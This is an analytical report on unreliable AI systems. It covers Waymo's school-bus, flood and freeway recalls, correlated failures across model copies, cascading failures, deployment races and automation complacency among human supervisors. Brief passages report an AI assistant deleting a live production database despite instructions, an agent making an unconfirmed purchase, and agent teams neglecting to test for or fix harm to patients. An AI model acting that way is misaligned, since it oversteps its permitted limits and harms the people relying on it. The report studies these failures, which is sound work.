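US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued along the other side. A media report prompted NHTSA to investigate (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened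 before.

Schools in Austin recorded 19 school bus violations and schools in Atlanta six, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. On 10 December 2025 Waymo filed a recall, which for a software fault means an update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus, or began to, and then moved off while its lights were still on or its stop arm was still out. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. This suggests that an update introduced the fault, a danger Koopman warned of when he argued that new software can invalidate a car's earlier record.

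Waymo updated the cars by 17 November and said they now handled school buses better than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

Another incident, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the Waymo was not unusually dangerous that morning. The car was right to ask for help, but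 its human backup gave the wrong answer, so better recognition of buses would have helped only if the car had not needed to ask.

According to the same NTSB account, the December recall covered 3,067 vehicles. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update.

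The continued incidents show that the update did not remove the problem completely, but they don't show that the cars pass buses as often as before. Nearly a year had gone by since the update, compared with about three months between the faulty release and the fix, and Waymo's fleet had grown. To compare the rates, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars had encountered, a number it demanded from Waymo in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). St-Pierre reports Waymo's statement that it has had no school bus citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, although police don't catch every violation. NHTSA's query is still open.

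### Floods and closed freeway lanes

New conditions exposed other faults. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded road, slowed down and drove in, and the water swept it into a creek. The car had detected something unusual, but slowing down is not enough when the water is deep. Electrek (2026) reports another flood-related incident in the city about two weeks earlier. Waymo stopped its service there and filed a recall ten days after the second incident.

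Waymo's cars had a similar problem on freeways, where they drove into construction zones at least 13 times in April and May. ABC7 News' *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (2026) reports that six of these incidents were in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that the seven all happened on one day. It also gives Waymo's explanation that the software had prioritised avoiding other freeway dangers, had not recognised the roadworks, or both. The first possibility resembles the Tempe and San Francisco crashes, in which one sensible aim interfered with another.

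Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the cause. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June, Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June, and the cars began returning to freeways on 25 June (NHTSA, 2026).

The cars were soon entering closed lanes again. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that on 5 November three of them drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on another freeway and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Citing the recall documents, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives a wider count of eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

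On 11 November California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the state's restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company had not yet found a permanent fix. The second concerned intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had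 finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November.

### How a good average hides a repeated error

Waymo's school bus incidents barely affect its overall safety record. Its cars were in about 183 injury crashes up to June 2026, while average human drivers would have been in about 1,024. If each of the 25 violations recorded by schools in Austin and Atlanta had injured a child, Waymo's total would have risen to 208, still about 80% below the human figure. Few parents in those cities would have found that reassuring. Koopman and Widen's proposal for separate limits on particular patterns of harm addresses this kind of case.

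Human drivers also illegally pass school buses and enter closed lanes, but for varied reasons, such as looking at a phone, being drunk or misreading a sign. Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, others are likely to do the same. This is why three cars could enter the same construction site, and why a fault that no tester noticed in August could appear in two cities within weeks.

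A good safety record also applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo had driven well over 100 million miles on city streets before it offered the public freeway rides, but those miles included few closed freeway lanes or rolling police roadblocks. Expanding to San Antonio similarly exposed its cars to flash floods. In each case the company had to start learning about new rare hazards in real traffic. Expanding slowly limits how many cars encounter a new hazard before anyone notices it, but doesn't remove the hazard.

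### Do recalls show that correction works?

Waymo's defenders can argue that these recalls show its safety system working. The company reported no injuries or collisions from the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall. In spring, it had kept its cars off freeways before any regulator ordered it to. It can also send a fix to every car within days, whereas other drivers learn very little from one human driver's mistake. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of state road-safety officials complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the many deaths human drivers cause.

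This is a strong argument against banning the cars. If Waymo's estimates are roughly right, replacing its trips with human driving would injure more people, even though the cars still have these faults. It is weaker evidence that Waymo can reliably correct them. The cars were entering closed lanes again just over three months after they returned to the freeways, and they continued to pass school buses after that update.

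Waymo also depended partly on outsiders to expose the problems. A news report prompted the federal school bus investigation, Austin's school district reported incidents from its own buses, and another driver filmed the Waymo at the police roadblock. People may miss similar errors where there are no cameras.

The lack of injuries is also weak evidence that the errors were harmless. If each closed-lane incident carried a 24% risk of hurting someone, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing eleven without an injury. The true risk may be far lower, but eleven cases are too few to show that. NHTSA also opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into a January Waymo crash that injured one person, though a collision alone doesn't show that the software was at fault.

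### Where driving is a poor guide to other AI

Regulators supervise driverless cars much more closely than most AI systems. Operators must report crashes, including many minor ones, to NHTSA, which can demand videos, software histories and internal documents. A company that fails to answer risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. California could also revoke Waymo's permission to use freeways without stopping its other services. Few regulators have comparable powers over coding agents or chatbots.

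A robotaxi also has a fairly narrow job. Waymo chooses its cities, maps them and can withdraw its cars from types of road they handle badly. The developer of a general-purpose language model can restrict some uses, but its customers keep finding new ones, and a request for legal advice may look much like a request for help with an essay. The developer therefore has a harder time than Waymo telling where the familiar conditions end, or keeping the system inside them.

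Finally, driving produces outcomes that people can count. A collision leaves damage, an airbag either fires or doesn't, and decades of police records provide a human rate for comparison. A coding agent may introduce a security flaw that nobody discovers for a year, and most companies have no record of how often their human programmers made the same mistake. An agent could therefore make the same error many thousands of times before anyone recognised the pattern, even if the error was as odd as driving past a stopped school bus.

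## Does the danger grow as unreliable systems spread?

A system can become more reliable and still do more harm, because people use it more. Wider use could also make brittleness more dangerous because copies of one model can fail together, one system's error can trigger another's, and competition can push organisations to deploy systems they haven't tested properly. However, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that unreliability keeps AI out of the jobs where its failures would matter most.

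### More uses and more uncaught failures

Suppose a company tries out an agent on 10,000 tasks while its staff check the work closely. It then improves the agent and releases it to many customers.

| | Trial | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Failures | 100 | 10,000 |
| Share of failures not caught | 10% | 50% |
| Uncaught failures | 10 | 5,000 |

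The agent fails a tenth as often after its release, but uncaught failures rise from 10 to 5,000. Most of the increase comes from the larger number of tasks. Even if people still caught 90% of failures, they would miss 1,000. The rest comes from people checking less carefully, which is common once a machine is usually right. With half of all failures uncaught, the company would have to reduce the failure rate to two in a million to keep uncaught failures at 10.

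A higher total doesn't necessarily leave people worse off. Each task is half as likely to end in an uncaught failure as it was in the trial. If people used to do the same 10 million tasks and made an uncaught mistake in one of every 1,000, the agent would halve the number of uncaught mistakes. Waymo's cars reduce injuries in this way. Total harm rises when people use the agent for tasks that nobody did before or that people did more safely.

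### When every copy has the same fault

The average number of failures doesn't show how many happen at once. Imagine 1,000 copies of an agent that schedules hospital staff, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. On average, one copy fails per day.

If the 1,000 copies fail independently, more than five will fail on the same day only about once in four and a half years. If a shared fault strikes them all at once, none fail on most days, but all 1,000 fail about once every three years. This is a common-mode failure. If there are enough spare staff to take over from 20 agents, they can cope with independent failures, but a common-mode failure leaves 980 agents without a replacement. The shared fault therefore does more damage, even though the average number of failures is the same.

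Engineers may be able to fix a shared fault everywhere with a single update. This helps most when the first few failures are visible and the rest haven't happened yet.

Faults can also be partly shared. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula for this case. If N agents make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

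(1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

The first part shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second part stays the same. If ρ is 0.5, even a million agents can't reduce the variance below half that of a single agent.

Ross and colleagues asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 invented market situations. They removed the part of each model's response explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the remainders. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for one model, and no number of models could have reduced it below about 0.010. More capable pairs of models behaved more alike, while having the same developer made no clear difference. This is weak evidence of a general trend, because seven models make only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them.

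The researchers also simulated a market in which copies of one model traded alongside participants who bought and sold at random. The price tracked the asset's true value more closely as the share of language models rose. The researchers then gave every model the same false comments, that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and that traders should use a lower one. When all the traders were language models, the pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. This was a harsh test, since real traders don't all read the same eight comments in every round. But it shows that shared behaviour that steadies a market when information is good can disrupt it when information is bad.

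### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Buying models from several developers protects against common-mode failure only if the models fail in different cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

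Kim and colleagues then simulated employers who use language models to rank applicants for the same kind of job and interview the top quarter. With 20 employers choosing at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all 20 used the same model, they would interview the same people and reject the other three-quarters. Some of those applicants would be unsuitable, so not all of these rejections are errors. In a second simulation, sharing a model also benefited applicants who got offers. They had more offers to choose from, so they tended to end up with employers they preferred.

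A shared model can do harm without any sudden breakdown. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a group of decision-makers can make worse decisions overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for each of them alone.

Researchers disagree about how similar AI models really are. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out that two independent models will often succeed and fail on the same questions just because some questions are easy and others hard. When they adjusted for difficulty, much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and for some pairs it reversed. But they also found that this adjustment can hide real similarity. If nearly all the models in a sample share a weakness, the questions they get wrong look hard, and their shared failures are mistaken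 for an effect of difficulty. For the main set of models they studied, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether question difficulty or shared weaknesses explained the failures.

A second model can't catch an error it shares with the first, whatever the cause. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because a more varied set of models would help with shared blind spots but not with questions that are hard for every model.

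In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, US Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, favour limiting how far the financial system depends on any single model. They argue that only measures taken beforehand, not monitoring, can remove the risk from a shared model. This result follows partly from their assumption that reviewing an irreversible action can't stop it. Their numbers are illustrative, so they don't show how large the risk is. Insurers are considering the same problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists reliance on a handful of developers as a way for losses to accumulate, but notes that each developer keeps several families of models that fail in different ways.

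### When one failure sets off another

Systems can also fail together because they are connected. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) explain its two main ideas in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving operators little time to respond. Perrow argued that accidents in systems with both properties are "normal", meaning inevitable but not necessarily frequent.

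Adding safeguards may not help, because they make a system more complex. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, partly melting the core.

Dulac and colleagues accept this criticism of backups but reject Perrow's conclusion that people shouldn't build the most dangerous of these systems. Engineers can also make systems simpler and loosen the connections between their parts. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart so that they have time to correct a mistake. Engineers don't have to foresee every cause of an accident, because some protections, such as lifeboats on a ship, help whatever the cause.

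The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows how quickly trouble can spread between automated systems. US markets were already nervous about bad economic news from Europe. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the agency that regulates futures trading, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that one firm triggered the crash by using a trading program to sell 75,000 contracts worth more than $4 billion while sellers were struggling to find buyers.

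FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the official findings. Between 2.41 and 2.44 on the afternoon of the crash, futures on the S&P 500 share index fell by about 3%. Traders who profit from price differences between markets bought the futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. High-speed trading programs then began rapidly buying contracts from one another and reselling them.

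In these accounts, the damage came from the way the parts interacted, as with the Mars Polar Lander, and no program had to malfunction. Regulators later introduced more circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply. These loosen the coupling by giving people time to find out what is happening. Companies could similarly make AI agents wait before actions such as deleting records or sending large payments, but they would lose some of the speed they bought the agents for.

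### Teams of agents that check less

Companies increasingly divide a job among several agents, which creates another way for errors to get through. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight others, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety.

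The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases than a single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five or less for two less capable models. But on a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how safe a team will be from how one agent behaves or how a team does on a different task.

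Agents in teams tended to stick to their own part of the job. They were less likely to test the whole program or discover that it would harm patients. When they did discover harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but explained the gap on the news task less well. Srinivasan and colleagues compare this to diffusion of responsibility in human groups, where each person leaves a problem to the others.

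Having agents review one another's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. These results suggest that adding agents doesn't automatically add checks, though the study covers only Claude models and tasks with a forced trade-off, so the size of the gap elsewhere is uncertain.

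### Racing to deploy

Competition is one reason people might deploy unreliable systems. Paul Scharre and Richard Danzig, two American defence analysts, have argued that rivals, especially militaries, may field systems they haven't properly tested because each fears falling behind. An army that spends an extra year on testing gives up a year's advantage to a rival that doesn't. Both may therefore skip the testing, even if both would prefer that neither did.

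In a 2018 white paper for the defence community, EFF, a US digital-rights group, warned that battlefields are open-ended and full of opponents trying to deceive a system, which makes unfamiliar inputs especially likely. EFF was most worried that opposing countries' automated systems could trigger each other and start a conflict by accident. Unlike the flash crash, from which markets recovered, an exchange of missiles may be impossible to undo.

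EFF also argued that rivals have a reason to cooperate. The United States and Russia would each be less safe if the other deployed weapons that reacted unpredictably to unfamiliar situations, so both benefit if researchers publish their work on making such systems predictable. The white paper supports its warning with reasoning and civilian precedents because armed forces publish little about how they test weapons. Its argument is a good reason for concern, but it doesn't measure how often rivals cut testing short.

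### The case that unreliability slows adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor make the opposing case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI systems are unreliable, and both worked on the study of agent reliability by Rabanser and colleagues. But they argue that organisations notice unreliability and hold back from using AI, so it spreads slowly where errors have serious consequences.

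Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, and modern AI methods were absent. They attribute much of the delay in adopting newer methods to safety, because complex models are harder to test for every situation and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration enforce caution. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand their road tests only as far as safety allowed.

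The same process should also limit extreme failures. A system has to do well at less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. A robot that steals paperclips because someone asked for them "as quickly as possible" would soon be sent back for repair.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies sometimes race to cut safety costs, as American steamboat operators and meatpackers once did. Those races ended when regulation made companies pay for the harm they caused. They think poor safety has already hurt the business of self-driving companies. Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its permits, while the more cautious Waymo took the lead. They also see no strong reason for countries to race, because accidents mostly harm the country that allows them. For example, countries raced to build nuclear weapons but did not race to build nuclear power stations.

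They exclude military AI from this analysis, so they don't address the case that most worries Scharre and Danzig. They also name social media as a civilian exception. A car crash is easy to trace to the car, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do. Companies therefore face weaker consequences for unsafe products, and regulators have been slow to act.

### What adoption figures and incidents show

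Figures on AI agents partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Serious Insights' *The State of AI 2026 Mid Year Analysis* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that 88% of organisations use AI, but that the share deploying agents was still below 10% in nearly all business functions. Organisations have been much quicker to adopt AI than to let it act for them. Unreliability is a plausible reason, since it was the most common concern about AI in an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, cited by Rabanser and colleagues. But cost and the effort of reorganising work also slow adoption, and the figures don't separate these causes. The figures also predate the second half of 2026, when agents became considerably more capable.

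Some organisations do give unreliable systems serious work. In 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live production database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues list the case alongside an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The Replit assistant evidently could delete the database before anyone had shown that it would reliably follow the instruction. Removing its ability to delete the database would have been a stronger safeguard than the instruction.

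*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more dangerous case, also from 2025. A weapons-detection system at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues consider the model's error ordinary. They attribute the severity to the surrounding procedure, which they say had no step for a person to confirm the alarm before armed police responded.

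One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples also weakens their argument. They cite Epic's sepsis model to show why complex models are hard to test, and therefore slow to spread in medicine. But hospitals had already adopted the model widely by the time outside researchers exposed its weaknesses, and buyers' caution can't slow the spread of a fault they don't know about.

A related weakness in the argument, which chatbots illustrate, is that people may not know in advance which uses are high-stakes. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the harmful effects of AI companions and sycophantic models surprised most observers. They also point out that some widely predicted harms, such as AI-driven election manipulation, had not occurred. Companies released chatbots as consumer software, with few of the checks a medical device would face, and some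 people then relied on them in a crisis.

### How far can incident counts be trusted?

It is hard to tell from incident counts whether harm grows with use, because the counts depend heavily on who collects them. Jiao and colleagues assembled 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. Of these, 1,143 came from a monitor run by the OECD, an international economic organisation, 141 from a database called AIAAIC and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor therefore supplied 24 times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database. Removing duplicates may have affected these proportions, but a gap this large mostly reflects differences in how the collections work.

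The number of reported incidents is roughly

number of uses × rate of harmful failures per use × share of those failures that someone reports

If reports double in a year, any of the three may have doubled. Reporters tend to cover striking cases, such as the bag of crisps, and may never hear about a coding agent's security flaw. Growing public interest in AI can raise the count even if nothing else changes, while silent failures go uncounted. Many incidents also have little to do with brittleness. In Jiao and colleagues' data, harm occurred most often alongside misuse, weak governance and poor fit with the setting, and less often alongside defects in the model.

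For most AI systems other than driverless cars, nobody outside the company knows how often people use them. Individual incidents can disprove the claim that organisations never give unreliable systems dangerous work. But without usage figures, they can't show whether such cases are rare, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies, or becoming more common per million uses.

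## Do people supervise a nearly reliable system badly?

Companies often have a person supervise an AI system that makes occasional mistakes. As the system improves, that person finds fewer mistakes and may stop looking carefully, which researchers call automation complacency. If this effect is strong enough, more errors could go uncaught with a more reliable system than with a less reliable one.

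### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described the problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but after a long period of watching an automatic controller, the same operator may keep overshooting as an inexperienced one does. Operators are also most likely to have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. They may not know what the process has been doing, either. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator in an emergency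 doesn't have that time.

Monitoring a system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

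Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, and that later operators would never learn those skills. The most successful automated systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

### Complacency in the laboratory

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, while for others the share alternated between low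 and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with an alternating one.

This result suggests that people relax once a machine's performance stops changing. It doesn't show that they watch good machines less carefully than bad ones, because the constant routines included consistently poor ones. When participants only had to watch, they noticed failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. That is more encouraging than Bainbridge's account, although the sessions lasted only half an hour.

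Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, tested more realistic levels of reliability, again with people who were also flying a simulated aircraft. High reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which got worse as they gained experience with the system. People who trusted the automation more monitored it less well.

Automating more of a job can cause a similar problem. Medical software might only point out abnormal symptoms, or it might also diagnose the illness, choose a treatment and control the pump that delivers the drug. Across 18 experiments comparing degrees of automation, more automation generally went with better performance while the machine worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). The contrast was sharper in the experiments where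 software went from analysing information to choosing actions. Most of the 18 used students, and the correlations measure how consistent the pattern was, not how much damage the breakdowns did. They also relate performance to how much a machine does rather than how often it fails.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, directly varied an AI's accuracy in an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter judged from 44 job applications whether the applicants were good enough at maths to interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so the right answers were known. The recruiters learned in advance roughly how accurate their AI was. They got feedback on the first 12 applications, and the other 32 counted towards a bonus of up to $20.

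| AI's accuracy | Recruiters followed its advice | Recruiters' wrong decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 27.7% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 24.6% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 25.6% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 85% | 15.2% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI, which is good evidence that they put in less effort. The evidence that they made worse decisions is much weaker. Their error rate was one percentage point higher, and a gap at least that large would occur about half the time by chance if the two AIs had the same effect. Dell'Acqua's main conclusion, that the better AI led to less accurate assessments, relies on a second measure that accounts for recruiters' confidence. The group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher on that measure's ten-point scale, a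 difference of borderline statistical significance.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. The instructions also said that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and the 75% AI only "well", so the wording may have influenced the recruiters more than the percentages did.

Collins also points out that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, while the recruiters using it were right about 74% of the time. Judging by the averages in the table, for every 100 applications these recruiters overruled about 8 of the AI's 15 wrong recommendations and 18 of its 85 correct ones.

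### People who check current AI

In a more recent experiment, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code for some tasks and defective code for others. The automatic checks caught some of the defects and missed others. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but when the checks passed, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't reveal the fault, and some misread evidence of it.

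The experiment shows that people can supervise actively and still miss a silent failure. It doesn't show that the agent's good record made them careless, because it compared kinds of failure rather than agents with different failure rates. Interviews with 12 regular AI users somewhat support that explanation. One examined an AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Others deliberately checked less when little was at stake, which is often sensible. Another felt their coding skills were getting worse. Bainbridge predicted this kind of decline, but an interview can't measure it.

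Supervisors may also run out of time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm reviewers long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. It also argues that approval is meaningless if the reviewer hasn't understood the work.

Some evidence is less worrying. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. With the AI's help, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller rise could easily be due to chance. So there was no sign that the AI's mistakes made people less accurate than they were without help, but people gained little where the AI most needed correcting.

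Research on driving is also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies found drivers supervising partial automation looked away from the road much more often. But some found that their mental workload was similar to that of manual drivers.

### Can better reliability let more failures through?

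Suppose a company improves a system twice, and its staff catch a smaller share of failures each time. The rates here are invented:

| System's failure rate | Share of failures caught | Uncaught failures per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1,000 |
| 2% | 30% | 1,400 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 95 |

The first improvement makes the system fail a fifth as often, but uncaught failures rise by 40%, because staff now miss 70% of failures instead of 10%. The second improvement reduces uncaught failures to less than a tenth of the original number. If each uncaught failure does the same damage, harm rises and then falls as the system becomes more reliable.

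Making a system more reliable increases harm only if the share of failures that people miss grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. After a large improvement, this is possible only if people caught most failures to begin with. People who already approve nearly everything without looking can't miss a much larger share. If people missed half the failures before, that share can at most double, so any improvement that more than halves the failure rate will reduce the number of uncaught failures.

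Dell'Acqua's mathematical model shows how a sensible worker could produce this hump. The worker can check a decision properly but finds checking tiresome, so checks only when the AI seems likely enough to be wrong. Suppose the worker thinks checking is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 5%. If the AI is always equally confident, the worker checks everything when it is wrong 10% of the time and nothing when it is wrong 4% of the time. The model assumes that checking always gives the right answer, so the better AI raises the final error rate from zero to 4%, and further improvements then lower it.

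That assumption matters a great deal, because if people who checked still got 6% of decisions wrong, they would do better to accept the answers of an AI that was wrong 4% of the time. Dell'Acqua expects the basic tension to remain when checking is imperfect. But the recruiters in the experiment were right only 72% of the time without help, less often than either of the imperfect AIs, so careful checking could help less than it does in the model.

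To show a hump in a real job, researchers would have to measure how often a system fails and how many failures people catch at several levels of reliability, after people have had time to get used to each. They would also need to count the correct answers that people wrongly overrule, and to compare similar failures. An improved system may mainly make mistakes that are harder to spot, so people could catch a smaller share without being any less careful.

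None of the experiments here does all this. Dell'Acqua's comes closest. Its overall error rate rose from 24.6% with the 75% AI to 25.6% with the 85% AI, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, then fell to 15.2% with a perfect AI. The averages also imply a much larger rise in uncaught AI errors, from about 1 in 100 applications with the 75% AI to about 7 in 100 with the 85% AI. The totals were similar because recruiters with the weaker AI overruled more of its correct advice. This estimate is rough, and it holds only if recruiters caught about 95% of the weaker AI's mistakes, which is surprisingly high for people who got more than a quarter of decisions wrong on their own.

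The low failure rates that matter most for nearly reliable systems are also the hardest to study. If a system fails once in 1,000 tasks, researchers need about 100,000 tasks to observe 100 failures. Bailey's second study tested whether people noticed a single failure over three sessions, which is more realistic but produces very little data per person. A hump is plausible in jobs where people check well at first, but nobody has demonstrated one in the jobs that companies are now giving to AI agents.

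### Remedies for poor supervision

One remedy is to display the system's confidence so that people can concentrate on doubtful answers. This works only if the system is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. In the study of 122 low-confidence questions, the AI answered only 46 correctly, so its low confidence was a useful warning. But people still did little better with its help on the questions it got wrong. A person can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing how to correct it. Displaying high confidence may also discourage people from checking the errors that most need attention.

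Making failures more visible has better support. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment dealt well with defects once a check had failed, so a company might gain more from better automatic tests than from telling staff to be careful. Bainbridge likewise wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can regain control of the process.

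A company could also plant errors to give its staff something to find. In the invented example, planting one error per 100 tasks in the output of the system that fails once in 1,000 tasks would make staff encounter errors 11 times as often. If they then caught 50% of real failures instead of 5%, uncaught failures would fall from 95 to 50 per 100,000 tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues did not test planted errors, but the benefit they found from varying reliability gives some reason to expect an effect.

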